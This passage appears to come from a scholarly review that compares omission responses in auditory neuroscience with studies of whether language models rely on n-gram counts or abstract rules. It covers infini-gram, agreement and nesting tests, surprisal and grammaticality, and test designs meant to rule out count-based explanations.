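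### When a sound is due and which sound is due

The mice heard the same sound throughout each sequence, so their omission response could reflect an expectation of that particular sound or of any sound at that moment. The jittered sequence shows that the response depends on timing, but it cannot distinguish between these two possibilities. To do that, an experimenter has to keep the timing fixed and vary which sound is omitted.

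Yaron and colleagues did this in ten anaesthetised rats, recording 990 single units (individually identified neurons) in the auditory cortex. They used two tones, A and B, an octave apart. Each of eight conditions had a sequence of 1,000 places, of which 5 per cent were omissions. The rest were divided between A and B in different proportions.

| Condition | Tone A | Tone B | Omission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
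| 1 | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| 4 | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| 5 | 20% | 75% | 5% |
| 6 | 10% | 85% | 5% |
| 7 | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| 8 | 0% | 95% | 5% |

The silence has a surprisal of 4.3 bits in all eight conditions. If neurons registered only that a sound was missing, their omission responses should be the same in every condition. If a neuron's response reflects an expectation of tone A in particular, it should respond more to an omission when A is common.

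Some neurons responded more strongly to omissions when a particular tone was more probable. Because the researchers chose each neuron's preferred tone by looking at its responses, they risked finding a relationship that was only noise. They therefore used the odd-numbered trials to select neurons with this pattern, which gave 123, and tested them on the even-numbered trials. There, the neurons still tended to respond more strongly when their preferred tone was more probable (a rank correlation of 0.34, where 1 would be a perfect ordering). Repeating the selection on the even-numbered trials picked out 61 of the same neurons, compared with about 18 expected by chance. However, about four in five of the 990 neurons showed no significant relationship with probability.

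Of the 123 neurons, 90 again responded significantly to omissions of their preferred tone on the even-numbered trials. Of these, 59 responded to the omission only when that tone was the common one, and 31 responded whichever tone was common. Of the 59 selective neurons, 41 responded to both tones when they were played. These neurons can detect either tone but react to the absence of only one, which is hard to explain if the omission response reflects only an expectation of any sound.

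The omission response could instead be a lingering response to the previous tone, because the tone most likely to come next is also the one most likely to have just been played. In the condition with 95 per cent A, an omission nearly always follows A, so a lingering response to A would grow with A's probability, as an expectation of A would. Yaron and colleagues subtracted each neuron's activity just before the missing tone was due, and found that a neuron's preferred tone did not predict which tone's omission it responded to most strongly (a correlation of −0.03). The omission response also grew over about 400 tones before levelling off, while responses to the tones themselves fell within the first few. A response left over from the previous tone should not need hundreds of tones to develop. Sorting the omissions by the immediately preceding tone would be a more direct check.

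The rat recordings are therefore good evidence that some omission responses depend on which sound is missing, and that this can happen under anaesthesia. But the tones came in random order, so the rats could learn only how often each one occurred. Expecting a tone because it is common requires less knowledge than expecting it from a transition probability, and far less than expecting it from an abstract rule.

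A model that has learned only that one sound usually follows another assigns a high probability to a next sound and a low probability to silence. Peters and colleagues cite earlier findings in humans, mice and rats that omission responses are equally strong whether the omissions come at random or at regular places. If every eighth sound were missing, a listener who had learned the pattern would expect the silence and should respond less to it. The equally strong responses therefore suggest that the expectation depends only on recent sounds.

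### One omission under two rules

To show that an omission response depends on a longer pattern, researchers have to compare the same omission in two contexts that differ in the pattern but not in the transitions. In 2011 Wacongne and colleagues came close to this by adding omissions to the local–global design. Their listeners heard AAAAB or AAAAA as the common pattern, with occasional trials in which the fifth tone was missing. In both kinds of block, the omission trials were four As and then silence. Wacongne and colleagues predicted a larger response to the silence where AAAAB was common than where AAAAA was, because it would violate two expectations, that a tone would come and that it would be a different one. Their EEG and MEG recordings showed this difference.

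According to *Predictive coding and attention in developmental cognitive neuroscience*, the results for tones supported the same conclusion, because a rare AAAAA evoked both a mismatch negativity and a late response.

Whether the two contexts have the same transition probabilities depends on how a listener treats the pause at the end of each trial. In *Altered hierarchical auditory predictive processing after lesions to the orbitofrontal cortex* (Asko, Blenkmann and colleagues, 2024), each block opened with 20 common patterns. Of the trials that followed, 75 per cent had the common pattern, 12.5 per cent had the other fifth tone and 12.5 per cent had no fifth tone. The table gives the surprisal of the omission in these later trials, calculated from these proportions, for three kinds of listener.

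| What the listener counts | AAAAB common | AAAAA common |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What follows A, within the five places only | 5.0 bits | 5.0 bits |
| What follows A, including the pause after the fifth tone | 4.0 bits | 2.4 bits |
| What follows four As | 3.0 bits | 3.0 bits |

In the first and third rows, the omission is equally surprising in both kinds of block. Any difference in the response would then have to come from what the listener expected to hear, and expecting B depends on the whole run of four As. The second row allows a simpler explanation. Silence after A is fairly familiar where AAAAA is common, because most trials end that way, but where AAAAB is common, silence usually follows B. A listener who tracked only transition probabilities would therefore be more surprised by the omission in the AAAAB blocks, which is the result Wacongne and colleagues found.

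Ending every trial with the same click would largely solve this problem, because silence would then follow A only when a tone was missing. With the proportions above, silence after A would have a surprisal of 5.0 bits in the AAAAB blocks and 5.2 bits in the others. Transitions alone would therefore predict a slightly smaller response in the AAAAB blocks, where Wacongne and colleagues found a larger one.

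Asko and colleagues used the design to study the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe above the eyes. They asked 12 patients with damage there, 10 patients with damage to the side of the frontal lobe and 14 healthy people to count the rare patterns. When AAAAB was common, its last tone evoked a smaller mismatch negativity in the orbitofrontal patients than in healthy people. When AAAAB was rare, the frontal P3a response came about 60 milliseconds later in the orbitofrontal patients. Their P3b, a response that follows the P3a, was unaffected, and they counted about as accurately as the healthy group. The patients with damage to the side of the frontal lobe showed none of these changes.

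Asko and colleagues take this as evidence that the orbitofrontal cortex helps generate predictions. However, they reported results only for trials with a fifth tone. A weaker response to a different tone could come from a weaker prediction or from a weaker reaction to change, and the omission trials could have helped separate the two. Their healthy listeners showed only a late response to a rare AAAAA, without the early one described for the 2011 experiment, so it is uncertain how early the longer pattern affects the brain's response.

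Recordings from inside the auditory cortex add to the doubt. Peters and colleagues cite a finding that neurons there rarely respond to omissions that violate only the longer pattern, but they note that the recordings may have missed the temporal association area.

Even with the transitions matched, a larger omission response after AAAA would show only that the listener had learned which tone follows four As, and counts of five-tone patterns are enough to learn that. An omission could reveal an abstract rule if one group of listeners learned "four alike, then a different one" from several sets of tones, another group learned "five alike", and both then heard four repetitions of a new tone followed by silence. Neither group would have counts for the new tone, so a difference between their responses to the silence would have to come from what they had learned about the pattern itself.

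## How much of a language model's prediction n-gram counts explain

If a language model's training text is public, researchers can count the sequences in it and compare predictions based on those counts with the model's predictions. This method is observational, because it uses ordinary text and changes neither the sequences nor the network. Researchers who study hearing, by contrast, can only infer which sequences a listener has counted.

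### From counts to a comparison

Researchers first compute n-gram estimates from the corpus. If a token never followed a given context, they back off to a shorter one. A popular method, "stupid backoff", drops the earliest token of the context and multiplies the new estimate by 0.4, repeating this until it finds a count. The resulting scores aren't true probabilities because they don't add up to 1, but on very large corpora they work about as well as more careful smoothing.

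Researchers then compare the two sets of predictions in one of three ways. Top-choice agreement is the share of positions where the model and the counts rank the same token first. Correlation measures whether tokens with high surprisal under the model also have high surprisal under the counts. A divergence compares the full probability distributions. For example, the variational distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and it runs from 0 when the predictions are identical to 1 when no token has a nonzero probability in both.

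The measures can lead to different conclusions. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the counts give them 0.6 and 0.4, the top choices agree, although the distance is 0.3. If the model's probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49 and those from the counts are 0.49 and 0.51, the top choices differ, although the distance is only 0.02.

### Matches of any length

Tables of counts grow so fast with n that researchers have usually stopped at five tokens. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) removed this limit. Its program finds the longest run of tokens at the end of the prompt that also occurs in the corpus, and predicts the next token from what followed that run there. It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted in dictionary order by the text that begins there. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list, so the program can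 count them by finding the first and the last. Counting a phrase this way takes less than 20 milliseconds in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens.

Researchers need the training text to count its n-grams, so this work relies on open corpora such as the Pile, which has about 380 billion tokens. If a developer keeps its data secret, a count of zero in another corpus doesn't show that the sequence was absent from the model's training data. Researchers also have to remove documents that overlap with the test text, because otherwise the longest match may be the test document itself.

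After this cleaning, Liu and colleagues found that the longest match gave the actual next token a probability above one half for 47 per cent of tokens in human-written text, compared with 29 per cent for five-token counts. The figure was over 75 per cent where the match was at least 15 tokens long. The method was good at completing words that span several tokens, such as *hippopotamus*, and stock phrases, such as *born in*.

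These percentages describe human text, so they don't measure how closely a model follows the counts. Combining the model's predictions with the count-based ones tells us more. GPT-Neo 1.3B, which was trained on the Pile, had an average surprisal that works out at 3.11 bits per token on the test text. Taking a weighted average of its probabilities and those from the longest match in the Pile reduced this to 2.88 bits. This could not have happened if the model had been reproducing the longest-match probabilities. For GPT-2 1.6B, which was trained on different data, the drop was larger, from 3.87 to 3.31 bits. Comparing a model with counts from the wrong corpus can therefore make it look less dependent on counts than it is.

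### Counts that skip or average over tokens

A network doesn't have to use every recent token, so Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, allowed a richer set of count-based rules. Each rule keeps, drops or averages over each token of the context, where averaging means that any token may appear in that position. A "rule" here is a recipe for counting, not an abstract rule.

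The table shows three such rules for the context *the tired dog*, with invented counts. It compares them with a model that gives *slept* a probability of 0.35, *barked* 0.40 and *ran* 0.25.

| What the rule looks up | Occurrences | *slept* | *barked* | *ran* | Distance from the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *the tired dog* | 10 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| *the dog* (*tired* dropped) | 200 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
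| *the* [any token] *dog* | 50 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.05 |

The third rule is closest to the model, and both have *barked* as their top choice. If the model had instead given 0.6 to *slept* and 0.2 to each of the others, the first rule would have been closest, at a distance of 0.10, and its top choice would also have matched the model's. So two models whose top choices differ would both count as agreeing with n-gram statistics.

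Nguyen chose the closest rule in this way for each token separately. The main experiment used a transformer with 160 million weights, trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and tested on 100 new stories. Nguyen also trained and tested a transformer with 1.4 billion weights on Wikipedia. The figures are how often the rule's top choice matched the model's, using contexts of up to seven tokens.

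| Source of the prediction | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longest match, fixed in advance | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| Closest match of any length | 65.6% | 52.8% |
| Closest rule, tokens kept or dropped | 71.1% | 58.3% |
| Closest rule, tokens kept, dropped or averaged over | 78.0% | 65.0% |

Choosing the closest rule with a different distance measure raises the values in the last row to 78.9 and 67.7 per cent, the figures Nguyen highlights.

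The first two rows use the same contexts and counts, and differ only in whether someone picks the match length after seeing the model's answer. This alone adds about nine points on both datasets. The later rows add more flexible counts but also more chances to find a match, since the full set contains several hundred rules. Nobody could use the 78 per cent procedure to predict what a model will do, because choosing the rule requires the model's prediction. Nguyen therefore calls the rules a description rather than an explanation, and warns that a set with one rule for every token in the vocabulary would trivially reach 100 per cent agreement.

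To guard against this, Nguyen also reports the average distance between the model's predictions and those of the closest rule, which fell from 0.74 with one token of context to 0.27 with seven on TinyStories. Some fall was to be expected, because adding rules can't increase the distance to the closest one. The size of the fall is better evidence that the rules describe the model's predictions, but a distance of 0.27 is still considerable. Repeating the selection with the same number of rules built for the wrong contexts would show how much of the agreement comes from having many rules to choose from.

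The fixed procedure avoids the problem of selection. On Wikipedia, extending the longest match from four tokens to seven left agreement unchanged at 43.9 per cent. If the model had worked by looking up the longest matching passage it had seen, agreement should have risen. However, long matches are scarce in a corpus of 4.4 billion tokens, so this is weak evidence about models trained on far more text.

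Nguyen also trained the small model five times on the same stories in different orders. Where the five versions made similar predictions, some n-gram rule usually came close to their predictions, even for contexts that were rare in the training text. Some of the remaining disagreement between the model and the n-gram rules may therefore be noise from training rather than a sign of anything more abstract.

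### Closeness to counts during training

The match between models and counts also depends on how long a model has trained. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined 1,418 versions of models saved at different points in training. The models had 14 million to 12 billion weights. Most were transformers, and the rest were Mamba or RWKV models. For nearly 78,000 words in sentences absent from the training corpora, they correlated each model's log-probabilities with n-gram estimates from its own training corpus, for n from 1 to 5.

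In every kind of model, the correlation with single-word frequency peaked first, followed by the correlations with bigrams, trigrams and longer n-grams in turn. As the correlations with longer n-grams rose, those with shorter ones fell, and they fell further in larger models. The Mamba and RWKV models were small and trained only briefly, so the evidence that architecture makes no difference covers only early training.

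Michaelov and colleagues then predicted the models' log-probabilities from word frequency, 5-gram probability and the similarity in meaning between a word and its context. Together, these three measures explained up to 98 per cent of the variance. The fit was best early in training, when the models did little more than reproduce word frequencies. It then declined, most of all in the largest models, but stayed at or above 50 per cent. During this decline, the largest models were already outscoring the smaller ones on standard benchmarks, which suggests that they had learned something the three measures don't capture.

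It is less certain whether larger models are closer to 5-gram counts. Michaelov and colleagues found that 5-gram probability had a greater weight in larger models after controlling for word frequency. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) reports that the correlation with 5-gram scores fell from 0.57 in a model with 70 million parameters to 0.44 in one with 2.8 billion. The results could differ because the second comparison took its counts from Wikipedia rather than the whole training corpus, or because it did not separate out word frequency. Being closer to n-grams can be useful for some purposes. In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy (2026) found that the most n-gram-like models best predict how long people look at words.

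### Why training stalls at short contexts

During training, the loss often stays near the level of a short n-gram model for a long time and then drops quickly to that of a longer one. Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, offer an explanation based on a simplified two-layer transformer. Each training sequence had its own randomly drawn transition probabilities, so the network could not store the counts in its weights and had to count which tokens had followed which earlier in the same sequence.

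In the experiment, sequences had 32 tokens from a vocabulary of five, and each token depended on the previous two. The first layer had two attention heads, components that copy information from earlier positions. At first, both heads averaged over all earlier tokens. Then both shifted to the previous token, and the loss stayed flat while the network predicted like a bigram model. Eventually one head shifted to the token two places back, and the network predicted like a trigram model.

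The pause happens because the gradient, which the training algorithm uses to change each weight to reduce the loss, is close to zero everywhere. Suppose that *b* always follows *x a* and *c* always follows *y a*, and that both pairs are equally common. A bigram model gives *b* a probability of 1/2 after *a*, which is too low after *x a* and too high after *y a* by the same amount. Changing a weight that responds only to *a* shifts both predictions together, so the gain in one case cancels the loss in the other. To do better, the network must use the token before *a*. But in the configuration that Varre and colleagues analyse, the head for that token passes nothing on, and the second layer ignores that head's output, so a small change to either part alone has no effect.

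The proof is exact only for infinitely long sequences and infinitely large weights, and it describes where training can stall rather than the path it takes. Varre and colleagues suggest that random noise or the curvature of the loss eventually moves the network past these points. The cancelling of errors is a general property of next-token training, so something similar could explain the order that Michaelov and colleagues found for corpus counts, but nobody has shown this for a full-sized model. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) also describes an initial trigram stage in transformers trained on artificial grammars. These results concern the order in which networks learn counts of different lengths. They don't establish whether abstract rules always come later, as Michaelov and colleagues suspect.

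### Where counts and rules disagree

A language model's predictions can closely match n-gram estimates even if the model doesn't use counts. A word that has usually followed a phrase will probably follow it again, so any accurate predictor's output must correlate with n-gram estimates. For example, a network that completes "X a b c" with "X" because it repeats the first token makes the same prediction as an n-gram table that contains "X a b c X".

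Most tokens in ordinary text are also easy to predict from nearby words, so they dominate averages. Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, measured how much recent text three models needed to predict a token correctly and confidently. For 75 to 80 per cent of the sequences they tested, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough. They included only tokens that the models already predicted correctly from the full text, so the share for all tokens could be different. Their shortest window was 32 tokens, which is far longer than the contexts in most n-gram studies and long enough for an abstract rule to apply, so needing only a short context doesn't show that a model relies on n-gram counts.

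A model can disagree with n-gram counts without having learned abstract rules. Nguyen's closest rule and the TinyStories model differ on 22 per cent of tokens, and these differences could reflect counts of longer n-grams, regularities the model picked up from the prompt, or errors.

A test sentence is informative when n-gram counts and an abstract rule predict different tokens. In "The cars that pass this truck are red", counts for *this truck* favour *is*, but subject-verb agreement requires *are*. Predicting *are* rules out only explanations based on counts of neighbouring words. One of Nguyen's n-gram rules keeps *cars* and averages over the four words after it, and this count may well favour *are*.

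Averaging over a position lets a count apply to sequences that never occurred in training. In one new story, the small model and the closest rule both predicted *play* after "Roxy loved to", and the rule allowed any token in place of the name. The same rule would work for a name absent from training. But it ignores the token in that position, so it could not produce the name again later. If Z never opened a training string, no rule built by keeping, dropping and averaging over tokens can predict that Z a b c should be completed with Z.

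Researchers can use an index of the training corpus to look for such cases before they test a model. They would need to check the gapped and averaged counts as well as the exact matches, and keep only sequences where each of these is either missing or favours the wrong token.

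## Violation tests on trained language models

Researchers can write sentences in which counts and a rule disagree, rather than searching ordinary text for them. They usually write a minimal pair, two sequences that differ only in whether they obey the rule under test, and compare the probabilities a model gives the two.

### Agreement across a distracting noun

Many of these tests use subject–verb agreement. Psychologists have long asked people to continue openings such as "The keys to the cabinet", as Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) explain in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*. People wrongly choose *is* more often when the noun in between, called the attractor, differs in number from the subject. Researchers can give a language model the same test without instructions by entering the opening and reading off the probabilities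 of *are* and *is* as the next word. If these are 0.06 and 0.02, the surprisals are 4.06 and 5.64 bits, so the model assigns the correct form 1.58 bits less surprisal, even though most of its probability lies on other words.

The correct verb after "The keys to the cabinet" is *are*, but a model that relies on counts of neighbouring words would choose *is*, because *cabinet is* occurs more often than *cabinet are*. A model might also choose *is* because it is the more common verb overall, so researchers also test "The key to the cabinets". A model that follows the nearest noun gets both wrong, one that always prefers *is* gets only the second right, and one that follows the subject gets both right.

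In 2016 Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg gave this task to LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one word at a time and carries information forward in its internal state. A network trained specifically to predict the verb's number was wrong in fewer than 1 per cent of cases overall, but more often when nearby nouns differed in number from the subject. A network trained only to predict the next word made far more of these errors.

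A correct answer could still come from a gapped count, because *keys* and *are* often occur together. So in 2018 Gulordava and colleagues added meaningless sentences, such as "The colorless green ideas I ate with the chair sleep furiously". *Ideas* and *sleep* are unlikely to occur together often enough in any text to supply a useful count. Their LSTMs, trained only on next-word prediction in Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian, still predicted agreement reliably. This makes counts of particular nouns and verbs an unlikely explanation, though counts of small words and endings that mark number could still help.

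### One dependency inside another

A harder test nests one subject and verb inside another, as in "The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids …", where *girl* goes with *loves* and *son* with *avoids*. Lakretz and colleagues expected errors here because earlier work on an English LSTM had found that only two of 1,300 units were crucial for carrying a distant subject's number to its verb, one for singular subjects and one for plural. In 20 Italian networks, switching off two units was on average enough to reduce accuracy to chance when a singular noun separated a plural subject from its verb. If so few units carry number over a distance, the outer subject should occupy them, leaving no reliable way to carry the inner subject's number.

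The researchers tested this on 4,096 Italian sentences of each type. The network made almost no errors when the two dependencies followed one another, as in "The son says that the friend next to the boy knows …". In nested sentences, it usually got the outer verb right, but it got the inner verb wrong more than half the time when the two subjects differed in number and other words separated the inner subject from its verb.

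The table compares two simple strategies for choosing the inner verb, using the case where the nearest noun is plural.

| Outer subject | Inner subject | Nearest noun | Correct verb | Following the nearest noun | Following the outer subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| son | girl | fathers | loves | love (wrong) | loves |
| sons | girls | fathers | love | love | love |
| son | girls | fathers | love | love | loves (wrong) |
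| sons | girl | fathers | loves | love (wrong) | love (wrong) |

A network that followed the nearest noun would be wrong half the time whether the two subjects matched (the first two rows) or not (the last two). One that followed the outer subject would always be right when they matched and always wrong when they didn't. The network made many more errors when the subjects differed, so its errors came largely from the outer subject rather than from counts of neighbouring words. It had learned something that reached beyond a short window, but not the full rule.

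Lakretz and colleagues then tested 61 Italian speakers, who read sentences one word every half second and reported violations. People also made more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one, although the outer verb is further from its subject. Unlike the network's, their error rate stayed below 50 per cent on the hardest sentences, but this doesn't by itself show that they did better than guessing. The researchers counted only missed violations. A third of the 540 sentences had a number violation and another third were fillers with other violations, so someone who guessed "incorrect" two thirds of the time would miss only a third of the violations.

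Transformers initially showed the same weakness. In 2022 Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues reported that four of them were nearly perfect when the inner subject and verb were adjacent, but fell below chance when three words separated them. Lampinen (2024) pointed out that the Italian participants had been trained on the task, with 40 practice sentences in each session and feedback after every answer, while the models had not. When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with examples, they outperformed the people and handled deeper nesting. His reanalysis of the human data suggested that people may have started at chance on the hardest sentences. The earlier failures therefore show that the transformers did not apply the rule without examples, but not that they lack it.

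### Predictions after an unexpected word

Agreement tests measure the response at the word that breaks the rule. In 2021 Bau and Andreas examined what models predict after an unexpected token. They compared the models with two idealised forecasts, a local one that depends on the last word and a global one that fits the wider structure of the input. In English, Finnish, Mandarin and artificial languages, the predictions of recurrent networks and transformers fell between the two. A weighted product described them well:

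p(word) ∝ p_local(word)^λ × p_global(word)^(1−λ)

Suppose the local forecast gives two candidate words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the global forecast gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With equal weights (λ = 0.5), the combined probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. A violation therefore pulls these models' predictions towards whatever usually follows the intruding word, without reducing them to bigram predictions. The global forecast need not come from an abstract rule, since a count that skipped the intruding word could have the same effect.

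### What the probability of a sentence contains

Agreement tests compare two verbs that follow the same words. Researchers disagree about whether a model's probabilities also reveal grammatical knowledge in general, and in particular whether ungrammatical sentences should stand out from all others. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* that probabilities do not reveal this knowledge. By "impossible" they mean ungrammatical, not absurd in meaning.

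One study took 50 ordinary sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water", and changed the ending of each in four ways. It then measured how much each change raised the sentence's surprisal in eight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers reasoned that if surprisal were a marker of grammaticality, the ungrammatical ending should raise it most.

| Ending | What is wrong with it | Rise in surprisal compared with *water cold* |
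| --- | --- | --- |
| *cold beer* | nothing, but the phrase is less frequent | smaller in all eight models |
| *water cold* | ungrammatical | |
| *cold tears* | odd thing to want | no significant difference in seven models, larger in one |
| *cold laptops* | cannot be drunk | larger in all eight models |

The models gave ungrammatical sentences lower probabilities than ordinary ones. But they gave similar or lower probabilities to grammatical sentences with odd meanings, so a low probability alone can't identify a grammatical error. Leivada and colleagues compare relying on it to diagnosing post-traumatic stress from a questionnaire on life satisfaction. People with the disorder may well score low, but so do many people without it.

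Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, derive from a simple model of how people produce text when probability should reflect grammar. A speaker has a message *m* and expresses it either grammatically (*g* = 1) or with an error (*g* = 0). The probability of a string *s* adds up all the ways it could have arisen:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

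They assume that each message has one grammatical wording, that errors are rare and about equally likely for every message, and that an ungrammatical string is usually a slightly garbled version of a grammatical one. Under these assumptions, the surprisal of a grammatical sentence is roughly that of its message, and the surprisal of its ungrammatical partner is roughly that of the same message plus that of the error. Subtracting the first from the second cancels the message's surprisal and leaves roughly that of the error.

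The cancellation works only if the two strings express the same message. Suppose an error adds 10 bits of surprisal, one message has 30 bits and another has 45.

| Message | Grammatical version | Ungrammatical version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common | 30 bits | 40 bits |
| Rare | 45 bits | 55 bits |

Each grammatical version scores 10 bits better than its ungrammatical partner. But the garbled common message scores 5 bits better than the correct rare one, so no threshold separates the two columns. In a real example, the small language model GPT-2 assigned a lower probability to the grammatical "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people rarely write about several moons.

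Word frequency has a similar effect. Hu and colleagues contrast "Cordelia went to the store herself" with the ungrammatical "He went to the store herself". The name is rare and the pronoun is common, so a model might assign the second sentence a higher probability even if it has learned the rule for *herself*. Length also matters. Each additional word normally adds surprisal, so any ungrammatical string is more probable than some longer grammatical one.

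To test the theory, Hu and colleagues used about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. They pooled the grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences without regard to the pairs, then measured the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Even with scores corrected for length and word frequency, the AUC never exceeded 0.75 for GPT-2 or for Llama-3-70B, a far larger model. Within minimal pairs, both models scored the grammatical sentence higher about 80 per cent of the time.

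The theory predicts poor separation, but a model that knew little grammar would also separate the sentences poorly, so this result isn't evidence for one explanation over the other. The accuracy within pairs is better evidence, but at about 0.80 it is only modestly higher than the AUC, which is on the same scale and is at most 0.75. The models still rank roughly one pair in five incorrectly, either because they lack the rule or because the pairs don't match in meaning as closely as the theory requires.

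Other results depend on the match between the paired sentences. Differences in probability within pairs correlated with differences in how acceptable people found the sentences. In English, this correlation weakened as the two sentences became less alike in meaning, as the theory predicts, but in Chinese it did not clearly weaken. The two sentences in a pair also tended to have similar probabilities, as the theory predicts. This result is less informative about whether models learn rules, because the sentences share most of their words and a bigram model would probably show the same correlation.

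The findings of the two papers are compatible. *Cold laptops* changes the message, while *water cold* adds an error, and the theory of Hu and colleagues doesn't require the error to raise surprisal more. Leivada and colleagues are right that surprisal alone can't be used to identify its cause. But their results don't show that the models lack grammatical knowledge, because they compare the sizes of two effects.

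Neither paper settles whether the preference for grammatical sentences comes from counts of word sequences. *Cold water* is much more common than *water cold*, so a bigram table would score it higher without any rule about adjectives. Comparing *a glass of cold laptops* with *a glass of laptops cold* would be more revealing. Both phrases are absurd and probably rare, so a consistent preference for the first would be better evidence of a rule. Hu and colleagues included 67,000 deliberately implausible pairs, which similarly reduce the help from familiar phrases.

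### Rules that contradict familiar text

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* reverses the violation test by asking models to produce text that violates ordinary expectations. The prompts describe rules of invented languages but include no examples of correct output. The study ran each task 50 times on GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, and Qwen with and without its "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their failures are weak evidence about the leading systems of late 2026.

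One group of tasks used pairs of letters that rarely occur together in English. The models had to write an ordinary story, write an ordinary story after seeing the letter pairs, or write a story in a language made of them. The table gives the median share of these pairs in the output after the researchers removed extraneous text.

| Model | Ordinary story | Ordinary story after seeing the pairs | Story in the invented language |
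| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen, thinking | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |

Seeing unusual letters is not enough to make these models write them. Llama, the only model without instruction training, used hardly any of the pairs even when told to. Its output in the invented language did not differ reliably from its output after exposure alone. A model could succeed at this task by copying strings from the prompt, so success is weak evidence that it learned an abstract rule.

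In a second set of tasks, models had to add an irrelevant verb alongside each main verb and mark the added verb with the ending *-qw*. When they were also told that the added verb should be unrelated in meaning, all the models chose verbs less similar to the main verb. This requires more than reproducing listed strings, because the instruction specifies a relation between words and leaves the choice of words to the model.

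The translation tasks are harder to pass by copying. In one, *-qw*, *-jx* and *-kz* mark past, present and future in the first language, but future, past and present in the second, so copying an ending changes the tense. All five set-ups came closer to the correct answer than random strings did. In a harder version, the answer used none of the characters in the prompt. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, Qwen with thinking had a median of 0.65, GPT-4o 0.06, and OLMo and Llama 0. Qwen sometimes produced the exact answer.

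The researchers searched eight corpora of training text for 19 strings from the prompts and answers. The only match was a phrase about zero as a word boundary or space symbol, which occurred one to four times in some of the corpora, in unrelated contexts. The researchers also used infini-gram lookup on 12 versions of the translation prompts. Only one version led any corpus to favour a next token that appeared anywhere in the correct answer, and none did when the researchers took the order of the answer into account.

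Continuation counts in those corpora therefore don't supply the answers. But GPT-4o's training data are not public, and the models could also have used familiar methods for decoding a cipher. The study scored only finished text. A violation test could compare the probability of the correct translation with the probability of the same translation when its tense ending is copied. This could reveal partial knowledge of the rule even in models that never produce the whole answer.

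### Where a violation becomes detectable

Surprisal measures only the model's output. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *In Machina N400*, looked for traces of a violation inside Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer that processes text in 32 successive layers. The title refers to the N400, a brain response about 400 milliseconds after a word that doesn't fit the meaning of a sentence.

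Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou used 1,520 sentences of the form "The baker near the school bakes bread", half of which ended in an impossible object such as *sunlight*. For each layer, they averaged the network's activity over the whole sentence into a single number and trained a simple classifier to tell plausible from impossible sentences. The classifier performed reliably above chance only in layers 18 to 30, with a peak AUC of 0.72 at layer 22. They suggest that the network, like a human reader, detects errors of meaning only after it has processed the sentence's structure.

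The evidence for this order is weak. A single average discards most of the information in a layer, so an early layer could represent the violation in a way the classifier missed. Another measure, which estimates how many independent dimensions the activity occupies, did differ between the two kinds of sentence in layers 1 to 6. Some of that early difference could come from the final words, because the plausible and impossible endings used different nouns.

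The choice of nouns also complicates the later result, because if the impossible endings were more often words like *sunlight* and *gravity*, the classifier could have learned to recognise such words rather than violations. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou acknowledge that using the same vocabulary may have helped the classifier on the test sentences. Even without this problem, the result would be about what bakers usually bake, which can be captured by counting how often *bakes* and *bread* occur together. A better test would make each noun plausible after one verb and impossible after another, and use different nouns to train and test the classifier.

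### Building a test that counts cannot pass

The first control is to search the training corpus for exact matches, gapped counts and averaged counts, to check that none of them can be used to predict the correct verb. If the training data are secret, researchers can instead use invented words to remove the relevant counts.

A prompt can introduce a noun, *zill*, that has the same form in the singular and plural, like *sheep*. One version begins "She bought one zill and three pots", and the other begins "She bought three zill and one pot". Both continue "The zill near the cabinets". A model that used only word statistics from the second sentence would predict the same verb in both versions. If the model shifts from *is* to *are*, it must have used the first sentence to work out how many zill there are. Including both numbers in each version prevents the model from succeeding by linking *three*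 with *are*, and varying their order controls for a preference for whichever number came last. The model also needs to treat *zill* as a noun, so researchers should first check this in simpler sentences.

This design also controls for length and frequency. The openings have the same number of words and the critical verbs are the same, so a general preference for *is* affects both versions equally. Where the violation is a change of word order, as in *water cold*, both versions contain the same words, but the researcher has to add up the surprisal of every word from the first difference onwards, because measuring only the last word would compare *water* with *cold*. Leivada and colleagues included frequency and length in their statistical analysis, but matching the sentences in advance leaves less for the analysis to correct.

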